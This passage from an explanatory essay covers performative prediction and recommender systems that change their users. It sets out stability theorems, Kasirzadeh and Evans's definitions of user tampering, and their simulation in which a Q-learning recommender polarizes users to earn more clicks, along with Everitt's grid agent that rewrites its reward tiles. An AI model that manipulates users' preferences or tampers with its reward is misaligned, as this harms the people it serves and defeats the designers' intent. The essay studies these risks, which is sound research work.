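Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives by the stable signal survives retraining if b is the same for every story. He also analyses feedback that varies from case to case, which can change the ranking. Suppose one story has a signal term a f\* of 0.20 and b = 1, while another has a signal term of 0.15 and b = 1.5. With λ = 1, they settle at 0.20 and 0.30. The second story has the weaker signal but ranks higher because its readers respond more to prominent placement, as they might to an alarming headline.

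### Why assume a signal?

Hardt assumes that f\* exists without trying to show it. In one sense this assumption is weak. If outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, the term a f\* is the outcome that a forecast of zero would produce, and this would be zero for every story only by coincidence. The stronger assumptions are that the response is linear, or becomes linear after a transformation that suits the loss, and that the signal doesn't depend on earlier models. The developer could test the first of these with randomized placements, as in the housing example.

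The second assumption is doubtful for anything people acquire a taste for. The subscriber in the first section preferred calm briefings until ten days of alarming ones changed that. A developer who measured f\* afterwards would find a real preference for alarm, caused by an earlier model rather than the current one. Hardt lets the signal drift over time and proves that the effect of the starting model still fades with retraining. But the proof compares two runs with the same drifting signal. If the briefings move the signal, two different first models can lead to two different signals, and retraining would track whichever one resulted.

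Calling f\* "quality" is also an interpretation, because f\* includes everything about a story that affects reading time and that the model does not influence, which may include a misleading headline.

### A stable model can exist and be out of reach

When the influence is strong but smooth and the developer cannot assume Hardt's formula, a stable model still exists if the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a bounded range. This follows from the same kind of theorem as the pencil argument. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above one. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but there is probably no efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from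 which no player gains by deviating alone.

The problem stays this hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the parameters. Hardt solves linear responses with a formula, but Anagnostides and colleagues confine each parameter to values between 0 and 1. Without those limits, finding a stable model only requires solving a system of linear equations, which is easy. The limits make the problem hard because some parameters may get stuck at the edge of their range, and it is hard to work out which ones.

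Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit for smooth responses in general, without relying on any conjecture about computation. Even a developer who could retrain perfectly on unlimited data might need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These are worst cases, and a particular loop may be much easier. If ρ exceeds one by a tiny enough amount, an efficient method exists for every case.

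A developer might try adding a penalty large enough to push ρ below one, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the story example above, the penalty replaced one equilibrium with a new one that ranked the stories correctly, but that result is not guaranteed in general.

### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems, the missing stable model and the one that is too hard to find, by letting the developer randomize. The developer keeps several models with a weight for each and draws one of them at random whenever a forecast is due. People respond to the forecast they actually get. A *mixture* μ of models is stable to within an accuracy ε if, for every single alternative φ,

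average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(φ, D(θ)) + ε,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. In this part ε is an accuracy and no longer the sensitivity. The condition says that no single model would have done noticeably better on the pooled data that the mixture produced. It is weaker than ordinary stability, because a model in the mixture may be a poor fit to the data from its own deployment.

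The school can find such a mixture by retraining on all past years instead of only the last one. If its first forecast is 60%, the next ones are 80%, 70%, 73%, 70%, 72%, 70%, and so on. Half of the forecasts are exactly 70% and lead to help, while the rest are slightly higher and don't. Overall, 70% of the students graduate, so in the long run no fixed forecast would have had a lower squared error on these records than the mixture's 0.21. Alternating between 60% and 80%, as the school did before, is not stable even as a mixture, because its error is 0.24, while a constant 70% would have scored 0.21 on the same data.

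The general argument uses *regret*, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm's average regret approaches zero on any data, even if an adversary sees each model before choosing the next case.

1. In each round t, the developer deploys θₜ, observes a case drawn from D(θₜ), and lets the algorithm choose the next model.
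2. By the no-regret guarantee, after T rounds the average loss on the observed cases is at most Regret/T above that of any fixed φ.
3. Each case is a fair draw from the distribution that its own model produced. On average, therefore, the observed losses equal the true risks, both for the deployed models and for φ.
4. The mixture that gives equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T is therefore stable to within Regret/T, on average over the draws.

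The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, because the guarantee holds even against an adversary, and real people cannot be worse. Common training methods have this guarantee. With gradient descent on a convex loss, accuracy improves at a rate of 1/√T. With a strongly convex loss, the rate is roughly 1/T for both gradient descent and retraining on all past data.

The argument also applies when several developers influence the same people, as navigation apps do, and when the data depend on every model deployed so far. The result for the second case is easy to overrate because it compares the deployed models with a fixed alternative only on the data that actually arrived. A music service can do well on this comparison after years of narrowing its listeners' tastes, because the comparison leaves out what those listeners would have liked under another model.

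The guarantee also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks in general. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss, 1 − (z − θ)² with z = θ and θ between 0 and 1, for which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25.

### How many deployments it takes

Each round of the no-regret method requires a new deployment. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In September 2026 they published a method that needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the target accuracy. For ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for gradient descent on a convex loss.

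The developer keeps track of which rival models could still beat every model deployed so far. After each deployment, the developer estimates the gradient of the loss on the new data. Since the loss is convex, any rival uphill from the deployed model does worse on those data, so the developer can rule it out. Each deployment therefore shrinks the region of remaining rivals. Once that region is small enough, no rival can beat all the deployed models by a noticeable margin. A theorem from game theory then guarantees that some weighting of those models is stable, and the developer can compute the weights without further deployments.

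For high accuracies, with ε below roughly 1/d, Farina and Perdomo prove that no method, even a randomized one, can do much better in the worst case. They build a loop in which each deployment gives exactly as much information as one query in a standard optimization problem, for which researchers had already proved how many queries are necessary. At lower accuracies, the older approach can need fewer deployments when the model is large. With a million parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 deployments, while the new bound is several million.

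If the loss is strongly convex and the influence is smooth with ρ at most one, the developer can stop randomizing and deploy the average of the parameters in the mixture that the new method finds. This single model is stable to the same accuracy as the mixture, even at ρ = 1, where the original convergence theorem gives no guarantee. Averaging fails in the school example because the average forecast is slightly above 70%, so the counsellors would help nobody and only 60% would graduate.

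### When the world also drifts

So far, the data have changed only because of the models. In practice, data also change for other reasons, such as when readers turn to housing stories because rents have gone up. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share w of each round's data come from an outside source that the model does not affect and that may change over time. The remaining share, 1 − w, responds to the model as before.

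The outside share dilutes the model's influence, so retraining brings models closer together whenever (1 − w)ρ is below one. With ρ at 1.5, a little over a third of the data coming from outside is enough. But the stable model now moves as the outside data change, so retraining has to keep tracking it. Lee and Zrnic measure success by adding up, over all rounds, how far the deployed model's performative risk exceeds that of the current stable model. Their bound on this total grows with the distance the stable model moves.

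The researchers illustrate the trade-off with a simulation based on credit records, in which applicants adjust some of their features to raise their scores. When the outside population changed at random every round, retraining did better if the outside share faded quickly. A large and lasting outside share helped when that population stayed fixed. The simulated applicants follow a formula that the researchers chose, so the result illustrates the theory but doesn't test how real applicants behave.

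Comparison with a stable model is also a weak standard, because a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. Lee and Zrnic therefore also study methods that aim for the optimal model. One method gives two halves of the population slightly different models and moves towards the one with the lower loss. Its guarantee holds only if the performative risk is convex, which is more likely when the outside share is large.

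### Outcomes for the people predicted

None of these results guarantees a good outcome for the people the model makes forecasts about. In the school example, half of the students get no help under the stable mixture, and 70% of all students graduate. If the school always forecast 70%, all of them would get help and 80% would graduate. The squared error would also be lower, at 0.17 instead of 0.21. But that forecast is not stable, because a developer who saw 80% of the students graduate would raise it, and the students would no longer get help.

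Here a developer who aimed to minimize performative risk would have served the students better, but this isn't true in every example. Suppose instead that mentors take on only students whose forecast is at least 30%, and that half of the students with a mentor graduate, compared with a tenth of those without one. Forecasts of 10% and 50% are both stable. The squared error is 0.09 at the first and 0.25 at the second, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than an even chance. The forecast of 10% is therefore both performatively stable and performatively optimal, although nine out of ten students fail to graduate with that forecast.

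## User tampering in recommender systems

A forecaster can lower its loss by making people easier to predict, but a recommender can gain more directly by changing what people will click on later. Kasirzadeh and Evans define when a recommender trained by reinforcement learning is doing this. They start from the Markov decision process in the first section, whose state records the results of recent recommendations.

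### Alice, Bob and the hidden user state

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example of two students to show that a recommender system's records of a user can omit part of that state. Alice and Bob have just joined a media platform, which has shown them the same three articles about politics at their university. Both clicked on all three, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but if it now recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on it.

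The model therefore needs another variable, the user state u, for whatever affects a user's response but does not appear in the record. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not specify how u changes, and they allow it to depend on everything that has happened to the user so far. They add only two causal links. The user state affects how the user responds to a recommendation, and a recommendation may affect the later user state, because people's interests can shift with what they read.

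### Reading incentives off a diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a *causal influence diagram* to work out what a recommender could gain from the second link. This is a graph of an agent's decisions, its rewards and the chance variables between them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to analyse systems whose causal structure is known even if the exact numbers are not. An arrow into a chance variable or a reward stands for causal influence, while an arrow into a decision stands for information the agent has when it decides.

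| Arrow | Meaning for a recommender |
|---|---|
| Sₜ → Aₜ | The system has its record of past responses when it picks an article |
| Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ | The article and the user's response enter the record |
| uₜ → Sₜ₊₁ | The user's interests affect the response |
| Aₜ → uₜ₊₁ | The article may change the user's interests |
| Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ | The reward depends on whether the new record contains another click |

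The record and the user state also carry over from one step to the next. There is no arrow from u to a decision because the system never observes u.

The designers intend some of the paths from a decision to a reward, such as A₁ → S₂ → R₁, where the system recommends an article on Monday, the user clicks on it, and the system receives a reward. The diagram also contains the path A₁ → u₂ → S₃ → R₂, where Monday's article changes the user, the user responds differently to Tuesday's article, and Tuesday's reward changes as a result. Rewarding the system for something its record leaves out, such as reading time, adds a second hidden variable to the diagram but does not remove this path.

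There can be an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable that lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The formal definition by Everitt and colleagues also requires that, for every optimal policy, the expected total reward would change if the variable developed as it would have under another decision while everything else followed from the actual one. For example, suppose the optimal policy is to send alarming briefings to the subscriber in the first section, who came to prefer them after ten days. If the assistant kept sending them but the subscriber's tastes developed as they would have with calm ones, the ratings would stay at 3 instead of rising to 5. The total reward would change, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the subscriber's tastes.

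This definition doesn't require the reward to rise. If calm briefings are the best policy, giving the subscriber a taste for alarm would lower the ratings from 4 to 2. The incentive still exists in this case, but the system gets higher ratings by leaving the subscriber's tastes alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. Their theorem covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Without such a path, the incentive cannot exist, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. A path means only that some assignment of numbers would produce the incentive. The actual numbers may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

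A recommender may manipulate users even when there is no causal path from its recommendations to their preferences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adapts Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender into an example with three kinds of content: comedy, drama and addictive videos. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommendations don't change the preference, so the system has no incentive to control it. The system can still maximize watch time by recommending only addictive videos, which many people would call manipulative.

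### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable in a certain way if there is an instrumental control incentive on the variable and that influence increases the agent's expected reward. Their first definition builds on this:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user state at one or more time steps.

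The second definition concerns the policy π that the recommender actually learned. Let π′ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no causal effect on the user's later preferences.

- The recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is a state s in which π and π′ recommend different things.

Learnability is necessary for exploitation but not sufficient. If changing the user cannot raise the reward, training would not favor a different policy were the recommender's influence on the user removed. If changing the user can raise the reward, training may still not find a policy that does so, because it ends too early or never samples the sequence of recommendations that would reveal the gain.

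A path in the diagram does not even guarantee that user tampering is learnable. For the subscriber in the first section, the path through u is the same whether γ is 0.90 or 0.95, but sending alarming briefings for long enough to change the subscriber raises the total reward only at 0.95. The size of the system's effect on people also matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so would be impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile. A system that can influence people easily will often have one.

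Fully myopic training removes the path, because it doesn't reward Monday's recommendation for Tuesday's click. But companies do try to reward recommendations for what happens later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests of one such method on Pinterest's home feed, using 1.5% of the traffic for three to four weeks.

The comparison with π′ helps to separate tampering from exploration. A recommender may show people unfamiliar content and get more clicks afterwards only because it has learned what they like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a temporary campaign that showed users a category of content more often than the system otherwise would have. Engagement can stay higher after such a campaign because the system learned from users' responses about a preference they already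 had. Such exploration would work just as well if recommendations could not change anyone, so π′ would include it too.

The second definition is still broad. It requires the policies to differ in only one state, so an accident of training could satisfy it. It also covers changes that users might welcome. Suppose a recommender shows a beginner introductory chess articles so that the beginner will enjoy harder ones later. In the world of π′ the beginner never improves, so the recommender would have no reason to prepare the beginner for harder articles, and the definition counts the difference as exploited tampering. The definition leaves open whether such a change wrongs anyone.

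### Tampering with transitions

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from *reward-function tampering*, in which an agent influences the parameters by which outcomes are scored. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates reward-function tampering with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward function initially adds a point for each rock there and subtracts one for each diamond. The agent can switch these values by stepping on two tiles. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is to make both objects worth a point and then push both into the goal area.

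User tampering changes how likely the user is to click, but not the recommender's reward for a click. The user is part of the environment. Since u is a hidden parameter of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, user tampering is a form of tampering with transitions.

Everitt and colleagues classify a similar case differently. They discuss the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which they would count as tampering with the reward process if the intended task is to serve useful content. The disagreement is partly about which part of the environment to interpret as the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues say that what counts as reward-function tampering depends on this choice. For clicks, Kasirzadeh and Evans's classification seems better, because a fixed piece of code turns clicks into points. The classification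 is less clear for the briefing assistant, whose subscribers produce the scores themselves.

The classification matters because remedies for one kind of tampering may not work for the other. Several of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse rely on a premise called *uninformativity*. It requires that

P(next state | state, action, reward parameters) = P(next state | state, action).

In other words, once an agent knows the state and its own action, the reward parameters must not help it predict what happens next. The condition is plausible on the grid, where the points for a rock don't affect how the rock moves. It fails for a recommender if u takes the place of the reward parameters, because Alice's interest in politics makes her next click more likely than Bob's.

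Designers could restore the premise by removing users' responses from the state, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning, because the system could no longer connect its recommendations with their results. They therefore rule out three kinds of agent for this problem:

- *Time-inconsistency-considering* agents plan by their current reward function and take into account that a later one may guide their future actions.
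- *Direct learning* agents treat what users tell them as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function.
- *Counterfactual* agents optimize the reward function that would have resulted if they had followed a safe, fixed policy.

Ruling these remedies out entirely may go too far, since a remedy that loses its guarantee can still help. Everitt and colleagues expect their assumptions to fail in many settings and recommend judging the consequences case by case. Direct learning faces a more basic obstacle because it assumes a target that the agent cannot change, and a recommender's choices can change what its users prefer.

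In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose an approach that does not need uninformativity. They would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, so changing the real user would not increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that nobody knows how to build a detailed enough model, or how to update it for changes that the recommender did not cause. If a user became interested in politics independently of the recommender, a system using the old model would keep withholding political articles.

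### A recommender that polarizes its users

To find out whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each click earns one point. The system sees only how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many of them the user has clicked on. The user state consists of three click probabilities, and the five types of user start with these values:

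| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles from then on. The simulator multiplies that probability by a random factor whose average is above one, up to a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research on people who saw opposing views on social media. Centrist users' click probabilities never change.

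The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates from experience. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end counted for almost as much as one at the start. They then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

For left-wing users, the policy had three phases. During roughly the first quarter of an episode, it profiled the user, mostly by testing responses to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it polarized the user by recommending mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it satisfied the user by recommending left-wing articles, which the user now preferred more strongly. For right-wing users, the policy did the same with left and right reversed. Centrists got content that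 matched their initial preferences, which suggests that the policy polarized only the users on whom this worked. The same three phases appeared with new types of user, including an extreme left-wing one who started with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05.

The published description does not give the size of the polarization factor, but an example with a factor of 1.2 shows why the phases come in this order. For a strong left-wing user, replacing a left-wing article with a right-wing one initially reduces expected clicks by 0.3, but raises the probability of a click on each later left-wing article by 0.08. The replacement increases total expected clicks if at least four left-wing articles follow, so polarizing the user helps early in an episode but not near the end. If the user's type is already known, the best plan is to show four right-wing articles and then 26 left-wing ones. This yields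 about 20 clicks, compared with 12 from left-wing articles alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from the shape of the policy. They do not report the second training run, with the causal link cut, that their definition describes. The inference is reasonable in this simulator because, without the link, the right-wing articles in the second quarter would serve no purpose once the system had identified a user as left-wing.

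### How much the simulation proves

The result is conditional because the researchers built polarization into the simulator. If opposing articles make people click more on their own side's articles, then a recommender can learn to use this without observing the user state or knowing the rule. The researchers say they did not aim to model polarization in detail and only needed an environment in which tampering was possible. That is a fair reply to the charge that the rule is crude, but only experiments with actual users can show whether real people react this way.

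A small change to the rules can remove the incentive to tamper. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulates users whose beliefs lie on a scale from −1 to 1. Articles close to a user's view pull the user towards them, and distant ones push the user away. The probability of a click depends on how far the article's slant is from the user's belief. The agent is a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. When it received a point for every click and lost one if the user left the platform, it shifted beliefs little on average. When it received points only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, it drove users to the two extremes.

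In both simulators, recommendations affect users' beliefs, which in turn affect later reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, a user who initially clicks on 40% of the articles from a favoured source may click on 75% after becoming polarized. In Sparr's, users with extreme beliefs click no more readily on matching articles than moderates do, so a system rewarded only for clicks gains almost nothing by changing users' beliefs. Whether a real recommender can learn user tampering therefore depends on whether users engage more after their beliefs change, which a diagram of the causal path cannot show.

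Another objection is based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's own baseline, a simple rule that earned about as much as the learned policy with no strategy for tampering. The rule recommends at random for the first third of the episode, then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The researchers think this makes their finding more worrying, because training converged on the tampering policy every time they repeated it, even though safer policies with similar rewards were available.

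About a third of the baseline's random articles come from the opposing side, so it may also polarize users a little by chance, as Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge. With the factor of 1.2 from the example above, it would get about 16 clicks from a strong left-wing user if it then settled on the left-wing source, compared with 10 if users could not change. The similar scores therefore do not show that a recommender can do as well without changing its users.

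The baseline doesn't exploit user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, since it would follow the same rule if users could not change, but it still polarizes them. Sparr's simple baseline, which also cannot plan for changes in belief, gathered users into seven narrow clusters of opinion. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes such side effects. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a remedy that removes the incentive to influence users. They likewise note that an agent trained this way may still affect users systematically while pursuing something else.

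The choice of algorithm raises another doubt, since industrial recommenders use deep networks and Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning. They chose it because it provably converges to the best policy. A deep network might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering yields more reward, so its failure to tamper would prove little. The convergence proof assumes that the next state depends only on the recorded state and the action, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that a recommender's record does not guarantee this. The better evidence is that repeated training led to the same policy. Still, the experiment mainly tests whether tampering yields more reward in this environment, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call for a replication with deep learning.

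In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train neural-network recommenders on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect to be offered. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards one such set of preferences and scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a myopic one, which was trained only for immediate engagement. When the researchers valued the same choices by the users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99.

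The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup where a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will have this property. Their experiment answers the doubt about deep learning, but it does not show how often changed users are more profitable.

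## Evidence that recommender systems change their users

In a simulation, researchers decide how strongly recommendations affect the user. With real people they have to measure the effect, and three different claims are often run together:

- Feeds change users, who behave, think or want differently because of what a recommender showed them.
- Feeds are optimized in a way that rewards such change, because changed users bring in more of what the system maximizes and training credits the system for it.
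- The recommender learned to change users because it pays, and would recommend different things if users could not change.

The last claim is roughly what Kasirzadeh and Evans call exploiting user tampering. Randomly assigning people different feeds can test whether feeds change users, but it provides much less evidence about why a recommender came to produce its feed.

### How much a platform can move clicks

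Clicks are the easiest response to measure. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a platform can change its participants' behaviour through its algorithm. Let a₀ be the present algorithm, A a set of alternatives the platform could adopt, and z an outcome for each participant q, such as whether q clicks on a certain link. Performative power is

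PP = the maximum, over a in A, of the average over q of E|z(q, a₀) − z(q, a)|,

where E is the expected value, since people respond partly at random. It is the average change per person under whichever alternative changes people most. The number depends on the choice of A and z, so a platform may have great power over what people click on and very little over how they vote.

The best-known measurement concerns online search. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) tested how much a search result's position affects its clicks, using a browser extension that randomly swapped or hid items on a results page before the user saw it. The 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks in five months, almost all of them on Google. The effect of position had been partly at issue in the European Commission's case against Google's parent company, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017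 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

The result that Google ranked first received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a loss of 44% of its traffic. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half. On the few pages with a shopping box, the researchers compared the top result without ads or boxes around it to the same result one place lower with the ads and boxes present. It received 66% fewer clicks in the second arrangement.

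These figures are lower bounds on performative power. The extension made only mild changes, because an earlier experiment on Bing had to stop after a week when users proved sensitive to lower quality. Averages can also hide individual changes, since a click gained from one person cancels a click lost from another. The researchers recruited participants personally, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

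The first result got the most clicks in every order tested. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep the order it already had. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's own order still had an advantage, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when placed first.

In the experiment, people clicked on different links because they saw different links first. This is not evidence that search engines change what people want, because the analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search has no effect on how the person behaves in the next. That assumption excludes lasting changes in the user state u.

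Since then, Fybish and Susnjak have proposed a matrix that classifies models by how strongly they change their data and how serious the consequences are. The matrix may help a developer decide what to monitor, but it provides no new measurements. Meanwhile, researchers who study social media feeds have used the same kind of browser extension to examine more than clicks.

### Effects on attitudes

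During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and showed others fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. They published the results in 2023. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that cutting reshares or like-minded sources did not reduce polarization. The chronological feed lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but it had no detectable political effect.

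Three later experiments did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and analysed them separately by the feed they had used before. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. Their browser extension moved such posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on three platforms at once. One ranking added news from a range of reliable sources, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage.

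| Experiment | Participants | Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | About 1,200 users of X | 7 weeks, 2023 | Opinions on policy and current news 0.12 SD more conservative | Up 0.14 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | About 3,800 users of X | 7 weeks, 2023 | None significant | None significant |
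| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users of X | 7 days, 2024 | Opposing party rated 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | None significant |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months, 2024–25 | Gap between ratings of own and opposing party 1.5 degrees smaller | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. The gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades. So a shift of 1.5 degrees is small for an individual but not trivial for a country.

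The effects in the last experiment may understate what a platform could achieve. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The extension also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so the people who write posts had no reason to adapt. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

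Experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues show that some possible feeds change attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group, a much more targeted change than switching between a platform's existing settings. Gauthier and colleagues instead tested the feed that X was actually running. They found no effect on polarization or party loyalty in either direction, but opinions on specific issues did change. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

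To explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect when switching it off had none, Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for users who had been switched to the algorithm than for users who had not. This could also explain the null result at Meta, whose chronological-feed experiment took the algorithm away from people who had long used it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomize which feed people had started with, and the quarter of participants who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently from the rest.

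### Lasting preferences and the identification problem

None of these experiments shows that a feed permanently changed what its users want. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their study ended, and the other two teams surveyed people while the altered feeds were still running. Some effects were probably brief. Anger fell or rose by about five points out of 100 when users answered questions inside the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in anger.

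The new follows on X also make it hard to tell whether a change in users' opinions would last on its own. The list of accounts a user follows is part of the platform's record of that user, and it can keep the feed slanted even if the user's own views would otherwise drift back. To find out, researchers would have to clear the new follows and then see whether the opinions lasted.

The problem is even harder with ordinary logs. The briefing assistant's ratings in the first section could have risen because the assistant improved or because the subscriber changed. The subscriber may also have changed for outside reasons, such as a rent increase that made housing stories more interesting. Random assignment controls for outside causes like the rent increase, which affect both groups equally, but it does not show whether the user changed or the recommender became better informed.

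In 2022, a Chinese video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling late-night viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that engagement remained higher for weeks. Each viewer got at most one boosted clip, generally under thirty seconds long, so it seems unlikely that the clips created a lasting taste for celebrities. The researchers attribute the lasting rise to the recommender detecting an existing interest in celebrity content.

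Clicks may also misrepresent preferences that have not changed. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that feeds built to maximize engagement promoted provocative content even when it wasn't what users really wanted to see. An alternative is to ask users what they want, as in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), where a language model interviewed people and built a feed from their answers. In that study, 48% of participants preferred this feed and 29% preferred the comparison. But if earlier feeds have already shaped what people want, their answers will reflect those preferences without showing what shaped them.

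### Estimating preference shifts from logs

Carroll and colleagues tried to infer changing preferences from logs alone. They represent a user's preferences at each step by u, a list of numbers that assigns a value to every item. The system sees only the *slate*, meaning the items on offer, and the user's choice from it. To get from choices to preferences, the researchers assume a rule for how people choose. When two items A and B are equally common in the slate, the rule gives

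probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^(−k(v_A − v_B))),

where v_A and v_B are the values of the items to the user, and k measures how consistently the user picks the better one.

They need an assumption because, in the formula, the choice depends only on the product of k and the difference in value. A user with k = 1 and a difference of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a user with k = 2 and a difference of one half. If the user's choices become more one-sided, the log could reflect a stronger preference or the same preference with less randomness. Researchers have to fix k, or otherwise restrict it, before they can infer anything about preferences from the data.

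With the choice rule in place, the method has four steps.

1. Train a neural network on past slates and choices. It estimates the user's next preferences, the choice rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training corrects the network when the actual choice differs.
2. To test a new recommender, let it offer a slate to the simulated user, and draw a choice from the network's prediction.
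3. Add that slate and choice to the history and repeat, which gives one possible future for the user's preferences.
4. Average many such futures and compare them with a baseline.

The baseline is meant to account for changes in people that the recommender didn't cause. Ideally, it would be the path a user's preferences would take with full access to all content and no recommender. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues use the path under a recommender that picks content at random, and call this the natural shift. It is a rough substitute, because random content influences people too.

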